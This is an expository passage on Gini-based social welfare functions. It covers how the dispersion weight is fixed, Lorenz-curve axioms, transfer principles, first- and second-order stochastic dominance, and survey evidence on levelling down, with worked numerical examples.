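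For Gini welfare in a society of three, each individual has a weight of 1/9 and each pair has a weight of 2/9. The incomes in A add up to 120. The worse-off members of its three pairs have incomes of 10, 10 and 52, which add up to 72. So W is 120/9 + 2 × 72/9 = 264/9, or 29.33, as before. The incomes in B also add up to 120, but those of the worse-off members add up to only 70, so W is 260/9, or 28.89.

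The neighbour axiom is the second in a series in Gajdos's article. Under the first, taking a small amount from someone does equal harm at every rank, so only individuals count and welfare is the mean. The neighbour axiom brings in pairs. The third allows transfers to matter more at some ranks than at others, but requires the difference in value between one transfer and the next to be constant. Then f is cubic and groups of three count as well. The series is infinite, and each axiom implies all the later ones. Gini welfare is the simplest case that includes any concern for inequality, which is a reason to choose it if one has no firm view about transfers at different ranks.

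### What fixes the dispersion weight

The axioms up to this point allow any λ from 0 to 1/2. A negative λ would contradict the Pigou–Dalton principle, and λ = 0 ignores transfers altogether. The upper limit comes from monotonicity. In a population of n, the richest person's weight is

$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{2\lambda(n - 1)}{n^2}$$

With three people, the richest person's weight is positive for any λ below 3/4. This limit falls towards 1/2 as n grows, so any λ above 1/2 gives the richest person a negative weight once the population is large enough. The most inequality-averse value that works at every population size is therefore 1/2.

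Ben Porath and Gilboa extend Gini preferences from distributions with the same total income to all distributions, and get a linear combination of total income and the Gini index. This combination is linear in incomes only if the index is the absolute one, proportional to Δ. The axioms do not determine the relative weights of the two terms.

Axioms for the Gini coefficient also leave a constant undetermined. Trannoy (1986), in *On Thon's axiomatization*, proves that four axioms lead to the index C × G, where C can be any positive number. C only rescales the index, so it doesn't affect inequality rankings, but it does affect the welfare function derived from the index. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson studied that derivation in *Measures of relative equality and their meaning in terms of social welfare* (1978). If an equality index is the ratio of representative income to the mean, multiplying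 it by the mean gives welfare. With 1 − CG as the equality index, welfare is μ(1 − CG), or μ − (C/2)Δ, so choosing C is the same as choosing λ.

The choice makes no difference for A and B, because they have equal means and A has the smaller Δ, but it does matter when means differ. The table compares both distributions with a society of three people who each have 33.

| λ | Ratio of weights, poorest to richest | A | B | Everyone has 33 |
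|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| 1/4 | 4 : 3 : 2 | 34.67 | 34.44 | 33 |
| 3/8 | 3 : 2 : 1 | 32 | 31.67 | 33 |
| 1/2 | 5 : 3 : 1 | 29.33 | 28.89 | 33 |

The equal society's mean is 7 lower than A's, but the equal society is better when λ is above about 0.33. A policymaker who accepts every axiom so far could choose either society.

One assumption that fixes λ concerns extreme concentration of income. *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings* (Aaberge 1993) scales its measures so that a distribution scores 0 when one unit holds all the income. This convention doesn't affect how the measures rank Lorenz curves. *Mean-Spread-Preserving Transformations* (Aaberge 2003) keeps the convention when it multiplies the measures by the mean to get a welfare function, where the scaling does affect the ranking of distributions with different means. If one person in a very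 large population has all the income, μ − λΔ is close to μ(1 − 2λ), so requiring welfare to approach 0 gives λ = 1/2.

That requirement seems plausible. With λ = 1/4, a country in which one person in a million has all the income would be about as good as one in which everyone has half the first country's mean income. Few people who care about inequality would accept this. But the example only shows that λ = 1/4 gives a bad result in an extreme case, and someone might reply that no rule with linear weights is reliable in such cases.

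Another assumption that settles λ comes from David Donaldson and Weymark's work of 1980. It requires that society's representative income stay the same when the incomes of the k richest people are each replaced with the representative income of that group. For the two richest people in A, who have 52 and 58, Gini welfare gives a representative income of 53.5. The Gini welfare of (10, 53.5, 53.5) is 29.33, the same as A's. With λ = 1/4, the group's representative income is 54.25, and the replacement lowers A's score from 34.67 to 34.58.

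Together with the earlier axioms, this condition requires f(q) to be a power of q. The only quadratics that qualify are q and q², which correspond to λ = 0 and λ = 1/2, and the Pigou–Dalton principle excludes λ = 0. The condition is convenient because it lets one number summarize the top of a distribution. Gajdos remarks that it may seem very demanding. Most people would probably find the judgement about extreme concentration easier to assess.

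### Sen's weights and "depression"

Sen more directly made rank-order weighting itself an axiom. The richest person's income gets a weight of 1, the second richest person's gets 2, and so on up to n for the poorest. This resembles the Borda count in voting, which turns a voter's ordering of candidates into equally spaced points. Equal spacing is a natural assumption if we know only the order of people's claims, though other spacings fit that order equally well.

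For three people these weights are 3 : 2 : 1, the λ = 3/8 row of the table. In general they correspond to λ = n/(2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as the population grows. The exact Gini weights are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, from the richest person down. Gajdos recalls that many economists found these odd numbers arbitrary and hard to justify. They are easier to interpret when halved to 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, because each person's weight is then the number of people richer than them, plus half for themselves.

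Sen's psychological interpretation of the Gini coefficient also gives λ a meaning. It adds up the "depression" of the poorer person in every pair. Stark and Budzinski (2021) develop this interpretation into a ratio of social stress to aggregate income.

On this reading, λ sets the exchange rate between depression and income. The average depression per person is Δ/2, so λ = 1/2 means that one unit of average depression lowers welfare as much as losing one unit of average income. There is no psychological reason for this particular rate. Stark (2024), in *A Note on Sen's Representation of the Gini Coefficient*, argues for a different one, dividing total depression by n − 1 instead of n because the richest person has nobody to envy. For two people, Sen's welfare function then equals the poorer person's income, which is the criterion associated with Rawls.

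A further difficulty with this reading is that it needs a moral judgement that envy counts and the pleasure of being ahead does not. Every gap that leaves one person behind puts another ahead, so Δ/2 is also the average amount by which people exceed those below them. Chateauneuf and Moyes call this excess "satisfaction", and suppose that society wants to reduce both it and deprivation. If satisfaction instead counted as a benefit, unit for unit, it would cancel the depression and leave only the mean.

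### Deriving the coefficient from Lorenz curves

Rolf Aaberge's derivation starts with preferences over Lorenz curves, which contain no information about the mean. It combines two independence conditions, one for each axis of the Lorenz diagram. His 1993 paper is an early version of *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings* (2001).

The first condition averages Lorenz curves vertically. If two societies each impose a proportional tax and distribute the revenue in the same relative pattern, without changing anyone's rank, the society whose Lorenz curve was preferable before must still have the preferable curve afterwards. The second condition averages the curves horizontally, by averaging the population shares that hold a given share of income. Imposing only the first condition leads to weights that depend on population shares, while imposing only the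 second makes them depend on income shares.

Only the Gini coefficient satisfies both conditions. To see why, suppose a fraction a of the population has no income and everyone else has equal incomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the horizontal condition gives this society a score of 1 − a, and the vertical condition gives it f(1 − a)/(1 − a), where f is the weighting function from before. These scores are equal for every a only if f(1 − a) = (1 − a)², which is the Gini's weighting function.

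Aaberge thus derives the square without assuming anything about transfers between neighbours. His result gives the coefficient a firm basis as a ranking of Lorenz curves, but it doesn't determine λ, which sets how much mean income a society should give up for a better curve. That requires adding the assumption about extreme concentration.

### Why rank should count and the size of a gap should not

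The size of a gap affects Gini welfare, because Δ is an average of gaps, but it does not affect the value of a further small transfer. In a society of two, moving from (0, 100) to (1, 99) raises W by 0.5, and so does moving from (49, 51) to (50, 50). Many people would say the first transfer does far more good, since it goes to someone who has nothing.

This objection is strongest when the outcome is money and an extra unit plainly helps a poor person more. A defender can then apply the Gini formula to a transformed outcome, such as the square root of income, and convert the result back. With the square root, A has a representative income of 25.1 and B has 27.5, so the ranking reverses. But comonotone additivity no longer holds for incomes, and someone has to choose the transformation.

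Gajdos sees an advantage in two separate functions. In expected utility, the curvature of u represents both how quickly extra income loses its value and how much society dislikes inequality, so a policymaker can't change one without changing the other. Rank weights represent the dislike of inequality without changing the value of income to anyone.

He also points to a result by the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Some people think inequality stays the same when all incomes double, and others think it stays the same when everyone gets an equal amount more. Kolm called the corresponding indices "rightist" and "leftist". Gini welfare yields an index of each kind, G for the first and Δ/2 for the second. Kolm showed that no inequality-averse welfare function can yield both if it satisfies the independence axiom. Having both indices is useful when policymakers disagree about what keeps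 inequality constant, but it hardly answers the worry about the person with nothing.

### Envy that adds up linearly

Gajdos cites another objection to the restriction to individuals and pairs, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In the distribution (0, 1, 1), the first person has less than each of the other two. A formula limited to individuals and pairs adds the first person's envy of the second to their envy of the third. Gilboa and Schmeidler suspect that the first person may feel worse than this sum suggests, because everyone else is better off.

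Like this distribution, (0, 0, 1) contains two gaps of 1, but now two people fall behind one instead of one falling behind two. Δ is 4/9 in both distributions, so Gini welfare deducts the same 2/9 from the mean in each.

Giving weight to groups of three removes the symmetry. With ν = 3, the deduction from the mean is 10/27 for (0, 1, 1) and 8/27 for (0, 0, 1), so one person being left behind counts as worse than one person being ahead. Someone who objects mainly to a privileged elite could coherently take the opposite view, and an exponent between 1 and 2 reflects that. Gini welfare (ν = 2) treats the two inequalities as equally bad, which is some reason to use it for anyone who finds neither view compelling.

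### Whether transfers lower down should matter more

The neighbour axiom conflicts with a widespread belief that a transfer does more good among the poor than among the rich. Kolm stated this belief as a principle in 1976. If the income gap between giver and receiver is the same, a transfer does more good when both incomes are lower. Gini welfare can violate this principle. In (10, 20, 50, 52, 54, 56, 60), the two poorest people have incomes 10 apart, and so do the people with 50 and 60. A small transfer from the person with 60 to the person with 50 raises Gini welfare four times as much as the same transfer between the two poorest, because the first pair is four ranks apart and the two poorest are only one rank apart.

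This leads to the common complaint that the Gini is too sensitive to the middle of the distribution, where many people have similar incomes. Gastwirth, in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive …?*, examines the complaint using small transfers and emphasizes the difference in rank between giver and receiver.

Kolm's principle also has awkward cases. *The Principle of Strong Diminishing Transfer* (Chateauneuf, Gajdos and Wilthien, 2002) describes one with eight people, which can be illustrated with the incomes (10, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70). The second poorest person has 30 more than the poorest and 30 less than the richest. Kolm's principle ranks a transfer from the second poorest to the poorest above a transfer from the richest to the second poorest. Yet the first transfer takes money from a relatively poor person and leaves the combined share of the two poorest unchanged, while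 the second takes money from the richest and raises that share.

Farhad Mehran and Nanak Kakwani proposed a rank-based version, in which a transfer across a given difference in rank should be worth more lower in the distribution. Gini welfare satisfies this condition only weakly, because it gives such a transfer the same value everywhere. In the extended family, values of ν above 2 satisfy it strictly, while values between 1 and 2 give more weight to transfers higher up. Aaberge's 2003 paper treats both directions as legitimate choices for a policymaker who accepts the Pigou–Dalton principle.

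Chateauneuf and colleagues consider a broad class of welfare functionals that use both a function u for incomes and a function f for ranks. They prove that, within this class, Kolm's principle rules out weighting by rank, and the rank-based version rules out curvature in u. Only the mean therefore satisfies both principles, and it does so trivially because transfers do not change it.

Their compromise applies only when two transfers have the same income difference and the same rank difference. The transfer lower in the distribution should then be worth at least as much as the higher one. Ordinary Gini welfare meets this condition by again valuing the two equally, while Gini welfare applied to square roots of incomes can value the lower transfer strictly more. Chateauneuf and colleagues regard the choice between Kolm's principle and the rank-based one as a matter of taste. But someone sure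 that transfers among the poor deserve priority will find it hard to accept the neighbour axiom, and therefore the argument that A is better than B because 12 is more than 10.

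## Where mean-minus-dispersion rules break first-order dominance

A gain for the richest person raises both the mean and the average gap between people. A rule that subtracts dispersion from the mean can therefore give a lower score to a society in which one person has more and nobody has less. Gini welfare never does this. In a large population, λ = 1/2 is the highest dispersion weight that avoids this.

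### Every rank has a positive weight

Suppose one distribution first-order dominates another, and write Q₁ and Q₂ for their quantile functions. The difference between their scores is

$$W_1 - W_2 = \int_0^1 2(1-p)\,[Q_1(p) - Q_2(p)]\,dp$$

The weight 2(1 − p) is positive at every rank below the top, and Q₁(p) − Q₂(p) is never negative, so W₁ is at least as high as W₂. W₁ is strictly higher because if Q₁ exceeds Q₂ at some rank, it also exceeds Q₂ over a short interval of ranks just below.

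The random-draw form of W leads to the same conclusion. Whichever two ranks are drawn, the smaller of the two outcomes is at least as high in the dominating distribution, so the average of the smaller outcome is too.

Ranking societies by the Gini coefficient alone, with the lowest ranked best, can violate first-order dominance. A = (10, 52, 58) first-order dominates (10, 10, 10), but its coefficient is 0.267 and that of the equal society is 0, so the ranking places the equal society higher.

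Not every gain for a well-off person raises G, however. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, write the coefficient as a weighted sum of income shares, where sᵢ is the share of the i-th poorest person:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2i - n - 1}{n}\,s_i$$

For three people the weights are −2/3, 0 and 2/3. Because the income shares add up to 1, G is an average of these weights, with each dollar counted once. An extra dollar moves the average towards the recipient's weight, so G rises if that weight is above G and falls if it is below.

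Stark notes that a gain for the poorest person lowers G and a gain for the richest raises it. In a large population, the effect changes sign at rank (1 + G)/2. When G is 0.47, like that of American family incomes in 2006, an extra dollar for a family at the 70th percentile lowers measured inequality. When G is 0.8, even an extra dollar at the 89th percentile lowers it. Cowell and Flachaire (2024), in *Inequality Measurement and The Rich*, call it apparently counter-intuitive that income growth among the rich can reduce measured inequality. They show that only two inequality measures both avoid this and satisfy the principle of transfers.

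### The limit on the dispersion weight

The rule μ − λΔ can be written as (1 − 2λ)μ + 2λW, where μ is the mean and W is Gini welfare. Both μ and W respect first-order dominance, so the rule does too when λ is between 0 and 1/2, since neither coefficient is negative. When λ is above 1/2, the coefficient on the mean is negative, so if two societies have the same W, the one with the higher mean scores lower.

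The weight on the outcome at rank p is 1 + 2λ − 4λp, which falls from 1 + 2λ at the bottom to 1 − 2λ at the top. If λ is 1, the weight is negative for everyone above the 75th percentile. Suppose a quarter of people get 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25. Two random draws differ by 1 with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.375, and are otherwise equal, so Δ is also 0.375. The score is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. If everyone gets nothing, the score is 0, so the rule ranks this society above the first. Gini welfare is 0.0625 for the first society and 0 for the second.

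A λ closer to 1/2 only makes the counterexample rarer. If a share q of people get 1 and the rest get 0, the score is

$$q - 2\lambda q(1-q)$$

This is negative whenever q is below 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.6, the rule ranks a benefit to fewer than a sixth of people below no benefit at all. With λ = 0.51, that threshold falls to about 2%.

Small populations allow a little more. With n people, the richest person's weight, which is the lowest, is non-negative when

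$$\lambda \le \frac{n}{2(n-1)}$$

That gives a limit of 1 for two people, 0.75 for three and about 0.56 for ten. At the limit, the score is the without-replacement version of Gini welfare, which does not change when the richest person's income rises.

Relying on the extra room for λ would be unwise, because a value that works in a small population can fail in a larger one. With λ = 0.7, a society of three in which one person has 1 and the others have nothing scores 0.02, which is above the score of 0 when everyone has nothing. A society of six in which one person has 1 and the others have nothing scores −0.03, which is below it.

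### Any function of the mean and the Gini coefficient

Economists have combined μ and G in many other ways. Let H(μ, G) be any score that rises with the mean and falls with the Gini coefficient, and write H_μ and H_G for the rates at which it changes with each. Amiel and Cowell derive the condition under which such a score always rises when someone gains and nobody loses. In a large population it is

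$$-\frac{H_\mu}{H_G} > \frac{1 - G}{\mu}$$

The left side is the increase in G that would cancel a one-unit increase in the mean. The right side is the increase in G when the mean rises by one unit and all the extra income goes to the richest person. Giving the income to anyone else would not raise G as much, so a rule that passes this test passes no matter who receives the income.

Gini welfare, H(μ, G) = μ(1 − G), has partial derivatives H_μ = 1 − G and H_G = −μ. The ratio H_μ/(−H_G) is therefore (1 − G)/μ, exactly the minimum needed to respect first-order dominance. With n people, the minimum is slightly smaller, (1 − 1/n − G)/μ, so Gini welfare satisfies the condition strictly.

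Gains at the top add almost nothing to Gini welfare, but they never reduce it. If each person in the top 1% gets another $100, the mean rises by $1 and W rises by one cent. The mean-minus-dispersion score with λ = 1 falls by 98 cents.

The boundary also makes Gini welfare useful to people who would choose a different rule. If a policy raises the mean without lowering W, it counts as an improvement under every rule that depends only on μ and G, penalizes inequality and satisfies monotonicity. Amiel and Cowell prove this by considering two ways to reach the higher mean. One gives all the extra income to the richest person, and the other raises everyone's income by the same percentage. Nobody loses under either method or any mixture of the two, and the mixtures cover every value of G from the original one up to the boundary. The policy in the earlier example, which raised W from 30 to 30.8 despite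 increasing inequality, is therefore an improvement under all such rules.

Two of the alternatives that Amiel and Cowell check, log μ − G and μ/(1 + G), satisfy the condition. An index that John Chipman proposed in 1974 and Camilo Dagum in 1990, μ(1 − G)/(1 + G), does not. Their counterexample gives 100 more to the richest of three people:

| | Mean | G | μ(1 − G) | μ/(1 + G) | μ(1 − G)/(1 + G) |
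|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3500, 4000, 4500) | 4000 | 0.056 | 3778 | 3789 | 3579 |
| (3500, 4000, 4600) | 4033 | 0.061 | 3789 | 3803 | 3572 |

The Chipman–Dagum index falls by about 7, although the new distribution first-order dominates the old one. The index's factor 1 − G already penalises inequality as heavily as monotonicity allows in a large population, and dividing by 1 + G penalises it further.

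With n people, a small gain at the top lowers the index if (1 − G)² exceeds 2/n. For three people, this means G must be below about 0.18. A's G is higher than that, so the index still rises when A's richest person gains one unit. In the six-person society (10, 10, 52, 52, 58, 58), which has the same population shares as A, the same gain for one of the richest lowers the index from 23.16 to 23.14. In a country of millions, almost any gain for the richest person lowers it.

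### Stark's weight on stress

The welfare function that Stark proposes, so that a large gain at the top can count as a loss, gives a weight θ to aggregate stress, AS, and 1 − θ to total income, TI:

$$(1 - \theta)\,TI - \theta\,AS$$

Aggregate stress is the sum of the income gaps between each poorer person and each richer one, divided by the population size n. In a society of two people with incomes of 10 and 20, it is 5. If the richer person's income rises to 30, total income rises from 30 to 40 and stress from 5 to 10. Stark's function then rises from 9 to 10 if θ = 0.6, stays the same if θ = 2/3, and falls from 2 to 0 if θ = 0.8.

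Total income is nμ and aggregate stress is nΔ/2. Dividing Stark's function by n(1 − θ), which does not affect its rankings, gives

$$\mu - \frac{\theta}{2(1 - \theta)}\,\Delta$$

So his function is the family μ − λΔ with a different parameter, θ. Equal weights on income and stress give Gini welfare, and the limit on λ becomes a limit of n/(2n − 1) on θ.

| Number of people | Highest λ that respects dominance | Highest θ that respects dominance |
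|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two-thirds threshold therefore applies only to a society of two people. In a country, if θ is noticeably above one half, gains at the very top lower measured welfare.

Stark wants θ to come from the population's own preferences and suggests a survey to find it. Respondents would say how much the poorer of two people must gain to keep welfare unchanged when the richer one gains. An answer of one dollar for every three the richer person gains implies a θ of 0.8, and an answer of nothing implies a θ of 2/3. Stark expects answers to differ between societies, with people who have lived for a long time under communism less tolerant of large gaps.

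Stark also proposes a logarithmic version, (1 − θ) log TI − θ log AS. With two people, raising the higher income lowers this score if θ exceeds half the income gap divided by the higher income. This threshold is 0.25 for incomes of 10 and 20, and 0.33 for incomes of 10 and 30. Stark infers that a richer society has more room for its top income to grow.

The logarithmic version is much harder to defend. With θ = 1/2 it equals half of log(1/G), so it ranks societies by the Gini coefficient alone. For any positive weight on stress, the score grows without bound as incomes become equal, because the logarithm of a number tends to minus infinity as the number approaches zero. With θ = 1/2, incomes of 1 and 1.01 score 3.0, while incomes of 100 and 110 score 1.9. The linear version never ranks a nearly equal but destitute society above a nearly equal and comfortable one in this way.

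### Levelling down

If a rule's score falls when the richest person gains, it must rise when that gain is destroyed. With λ = 1, distribution A, (10, 52, 58), scores 18.67. If a fire destroys 6 of the richest person's 58, the distribution becomes (10, 52, 52) and the score rises to 19.33, while Gini welfare falls from 29.33 to 28.67.

When λ is above 1/2, the rule favours destroying any part of an outcome that is enjoyed by less than a share 1 − 1/(2λ) of people. With λ = 1, it favours reducing everyone above the median to the median and discarding the difference. With λ = 0.6, it favours reducing everyone in the top sixth to the lowest level in that group.

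Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, it would be better in one way if sighted people became blind, even if this did nothing for those who are already blind. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian philosopher, accepts that the change would be better in one way but denies that it would be better overall, because equality is not all that matters. Gini welfare fits his reply. When the fire destroys part of the top income in A, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.267 to 0.246, which reflects the gain in equality, but W also falls, which reflects the overall loss. Under a rule with λ above 1/2, the gain in equality can outweigh the lost income, so that the distribution ranks higher overall after the destruction.

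The Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, supports the same conclusion. First-order dominance is more demanding, because it also approves changes in which some people lose, provided that others take their ranks. But a rule with a negative weight at the top violates even the Pareto principle, since it ranks a distribution lower when only the richest person's income rises. A critic of dominance therefore cannot defend such a rule by rejecting anonymity while keeping the Pareto principle.

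### Harm that incomes leave out

The Pareto principle is about how well off people are, which income may not fully measure. If people suffer from falling further behind, a gain at the top makes others worse off, so the principle no longer applies.

Schmidt and Wichardt (2018), in *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index*, work out what follows for total welfare. They start from a model of individual preferences that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A person's well-being is their income xᵢ, minus α times their average shortfall from other people, minus β times their average lead over other people:

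$$V_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{x_j > x_i}(x_j - x_i) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{x_k < x_i}(x_i - x_k)$$

In a large population, the average of V is μ[1 − (α + β)G], or μ − λΔ with λ = (α + β)/2. An extra dollar for the richest person lowers V by α/(n − 1) for each of the n − 1 others, or α in total. The richest person's V rises by 1 − β rather than 1, because they dislike being further ahead. The sum of V changes by 1 − α − β, so the top income has a negative weight only if α + β is greater than 1.

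The evidence puts α + β below 1. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. At those averages, an extra dollar at the top would add about 20 cents to total well-being, and λ would be about 0.4. Even if α were 0.642, the upper end of their 95% interval, the sum would be just under 1 with β at its average.

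Such figures need care. Schmidt and Wichardt warn that the Fehr–Schmidt formula is a simplification, probably meant to explain individual behaviour and not to be added up across a society. It is also unclear whether the parameters measure distress. Someone who gives up money to narrow a gap may be acting on a moral belief about fairness, and it would be odd to count that belief as a harm to them.

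If a higher top income really harms the poorer person, one can include that harm in the outcome and leave λ at 1/2. In the earlier example with incomes of 10 and 20, raising the top income to 30 changes well-being from (5.33, 16.69) to (0.66, 23.38) at the average values of α and β. Neither distribution of well-being dominates the other, because the poorer person is worse off and the richer person is better off. Gini welfare falls from 8.17 to 6.34 when applied to well-being, although it rises from 12.5 to 15 when applied to income. The fall agrees with Stark's judgement about the top income without giving anyone a negative weight.

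The effect is even stronger in a large population. A dollar for the richest person lowers everyone else's well-being slightly, and the others have nearly all the weight in W, so any positive α makes the score fall. Some people will think this counts the same gaps twice, once as distress and again as inequality in the well-being that remains. Anyone who objects to inequality only because of the distress it causes should use the average of V instead, and on the estimates above would then welcome the gain.

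### Whether people accept monotonicity

Surveys about health suggest that many people do want to prevent some gains at the top. In *Is more health always better?*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009) describe interviews from 1999 with a representative sample of Spaniards. Life expectancy was 75 years for the higher social class and 70 for the lower. One health programme would add two years for both classes. Another, at the same cost, would add four years for the lower class and none for the higher. The interviewers then reduced the four years in steps to two, so that the programmes differed only in whether the higher class also gained two years. Of 973 respondents, 57% still chose the programme that gave the higher class nothing.

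Critics doubted the questionnaire because respondents could not say they were indifferent, and the gradual steps might have led them to stick with their first choice for too long. Abásolo and Tsuchiya therefore ran a new survey in 2004, starting from life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. It let respondents say they were indifferent in the opening question and gave some of them the steps in random order, which made no significant difference. It also added a harder choice, in which the egalitarian programme gave only the lower class extra life, a year and a half. This would leave the classes at 78 and 74.5 years instead of 80 and 75, so both would live shorter lives than under the alternative. Of the 327 respondents who got this version, 50.5% preferred the egalitarian programme.

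Even someone who cares only about the worse-off class could not make that choice. If the two classes are equal in size, a rule of the form μ − λΔ produces that choice only when λ exceeds 5/3, more than three times the limit.

Another question fixed the lower class's gain at two years and varied the higher class's gain. Given a choice between two years and two and a half for the higher class, 49.4% of 341 respondents preferred two, 37.5% preferred two and a half, and 13.2% were indifferent. When the larger gain was four and a half years, 62.7% rejected it. Abásolo and Tsuchiya conclude that concern for equality overrides concern for total health once people regard the gap as too large.

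Students who ranked income distributions behaved differently and mostly respected first-order dominance. Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, asked 252 students in Hannover to rank twelve distributions, each with one income for every fifth of a population, and then paid some of them according to the rankings. In one comparison, everyone in one society had €30,000, while in the other the poorest fifth had €35,000 and the mean was €47,000. Preferring the equal society would be levelling down. In comparisons like this one, where the lowest income in one society was above the highest in the other, between 80% and 92% of rankings favoured the richer society, depending on the version of the experiment. Compliance with ordinary first-order dominance was similarly high, but only about 60% of rankings agreed with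 Lorenz dominance.

Traub and colleagues could also check whether violations came from a concern for equality, because the dominating distribution was less equal in some pairs but not in others. Violations were not significantly more common in the pairs where it was less equal, which suggests that they came more from mistakes than from egalitarian conviction.

Compliance was also high among students who ranked distributions for others and had no money at stake, so self-interest does not explain the contrast with the Spanish results. The samples and the goods differ, and people may object more to unequal lifespans than to unequal incomes. Another likely reason is that the Spanish questions named the social classes. Abásolo and Tsuchiya found that a third of respondents did not treat rich and poor symmetrically even when both groups started with the same life expectancy, and nearly all of these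 favoured the poor. They also suggest that some respondents may have been thinking that the higher class can pay for private care. A distribution of life expectancies contains no information about wealth, so no rule that ranks such distributions can reflect this concern.

Traub and colleagues add that high rejection rates do not refute a normative axiom. Still, a health ministry using Gini welfare should expect many people to disagree with it about gains for the better-off. Raising λ to match the survey answers would be a poor remedy, because at λ = 5/3, cutting every lifespan above the 30th percentile down to that level would increase Gini welfare.

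## Second-order dominance and distributions whose Lorenz curves cross

Second-order dominance compares the heights GL(p) of two generalized Lorenz curves at every rank p. Gini welfare is twice the area under the curve, so ranking by it compares only the areas. The area is 14.67 for A and 14.44 for B, which gives Gini welfare of 29.33 and 28.89, respectively.

If one distribution second-order dominates another, its generalized Lorenz curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. Because the curves are continuous, the dominating distribution's curve is higher over some interval, so the area under it is strictly larger. Gini welfare therefore agrees with second-order dominance. So does μ − λΔ when 0 < λ ≤ 1/2, because it is then a weighted average of Gini welfare and the mean. The mean is the height of the curve at p = 1, so it is at least as high for the dominating distribution.

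Every member of the extended Gini family with ν above 1 agrees too. (The family replaces the square in the integral of (1 − F)² with a power ν.) Integration by parts turns the weights on people into weights on the heights of the curve:

$$W_\nu = \int_0^1 \nu(\nu - 1)(1 - p)^{\nu - 2}\,GL(p)\,dp$$

The weight is 2 at every rank when ν = 2, and 6(1 − p) when ν = 3, which falls from 6 at the bottom to 0 at the top. For every ν, the weights are positive below the top rank, so members of the family can disagree about two distributions with equal means only if their Lorenz curves cross.

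### Yitzhaki's conditions

In 1982 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki showed how to use two numbers to check for dominance. If distribution 1 dominates distribution 2, by either the first-order or the second-order criterion, then

$$\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_1 - \frac{\Delta_1}{2} \ge \mu_2 - \frac{\Delta_2}{2}$$

Shalit and Yitzhaki (1982), in *Mean-Gini, Portfolio Theory and the Pricing of Risky Assets*, illustrate the second condition with two investments. The return on the first is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the return on the second between 2 and 4. The second has a higher mean (3 against 0.5) but also a higher Δ/2 (0.33 against 0.17), so requiring both a higher mean and lower dispersion leaves the two unranked. Yet the worst return on the second is better than the best return on the first. Subtracting Δ/2 from the mean gives 2.67 for the second and 0.33 for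 the first, which eliminates the first.

From a long list, one can discard any option if another has a higher W and at least as high a mean. No option on the list dominates any that remain. But the procedure may also discard undominated options. For example, it discards B because A has the same mean and a higher W.

The two necessary conditions for dominance are also sufficient if the means are equal and the distribution functions differ but cross at most once. Then one distribution has higher outcomes at the bottom and lower ones at the top. Its running total moves ahead, and the lead shrinks to zero by p = 1, so its generalized Lorenz curve is never lower and it has the higher W. This result doesn't apply to A and B, whose distribution functions cross twice.

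When the means differ, a single crossing of the distribution functions does not guarantee that the distribution with the higher mean and higher Gini welfare dominates. For example, (0, 100) has a mean of 50 and a Gini welfare of 25, while (1, 1) has a mean and Gini welfare of 1. Their distribution functions cross once, but the first distribution does not dominate because its poorer person has 0 rather than 1. With one crossing and unequal means, the distribution with the higher mean dominates if it also has the higher outcomes at the bottom.

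### The judgement that separates A from B

B's generalized Lorenz curve is higher than A's to the left of the point where they cross, and the area between the curves there is 0.81. A's curve is higher to the right, where the area is 1.03. Gini welfare weights both areas equally, so it ranks A higher. With ν = 3, heights on the left get more weight, and B ranks higher.

| | Weight on poorest | Weight on middle | Weight on richest | A | B |
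|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini welfare (ν = 2) | 15/27 | 9/27 | 3/27 | 29.33 | 28.89 |
| Extended Gini (ν = 3) | 19/27 | 7/27 | 1/27 | 22.67 | 24.44 |

This reversal comes from a value judgement about how to weigh the two transfers that turn B into A, in which the middle person receives 12 units from the richest and 10 from the poorest. Let r be the value of moving one unit from the middle person to the poorest, divided by the value of moving one unit from the richest to the middle person. A is better than B exactly when 12 > 10r, or r < 1.2.

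The value of r is 1 for Gini welfare and 2 for the extended Gini with ν = 3. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires only that both kinds of transfer increase welfare, so it allows any positive r.

Whether A or B is better therefore depends on whether a transfer from the middle person to the poorest is worth at least a fifth more than a transfer from the richest person to the middle one. Many people would say it is, since the poorest person has only 10 in A and 20 in B. They should prefer B, so Gini welfare is the wrong criterion for them.

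### Third-degree dominance

Someone who doesn't want to commit to one set of weights can look for a ranking on which a narrower group of criteria agree. Pietro Muliere and Marco Scarsini proposed a way to do this in 1989, called inverse stochastic dominance. It works with the quantile function Q, which is the inverse of F. The first degree compares Q at every rank, and the second compares running totals of Q, which are the generalized Lorenz curves. The third compares the running area under those curves,

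$$\int_0^u GL(p)\,dp \quad \text{for every } u \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

and each higher degree integrates once more. The usual sequence of dominance criteria integrates F instead. Muliere (2015), in *Inverse Stochastic dominance, inequality measures and Gini index*, explains that the two sequences are equivalent at the first and second degrees but not from the third onwards.

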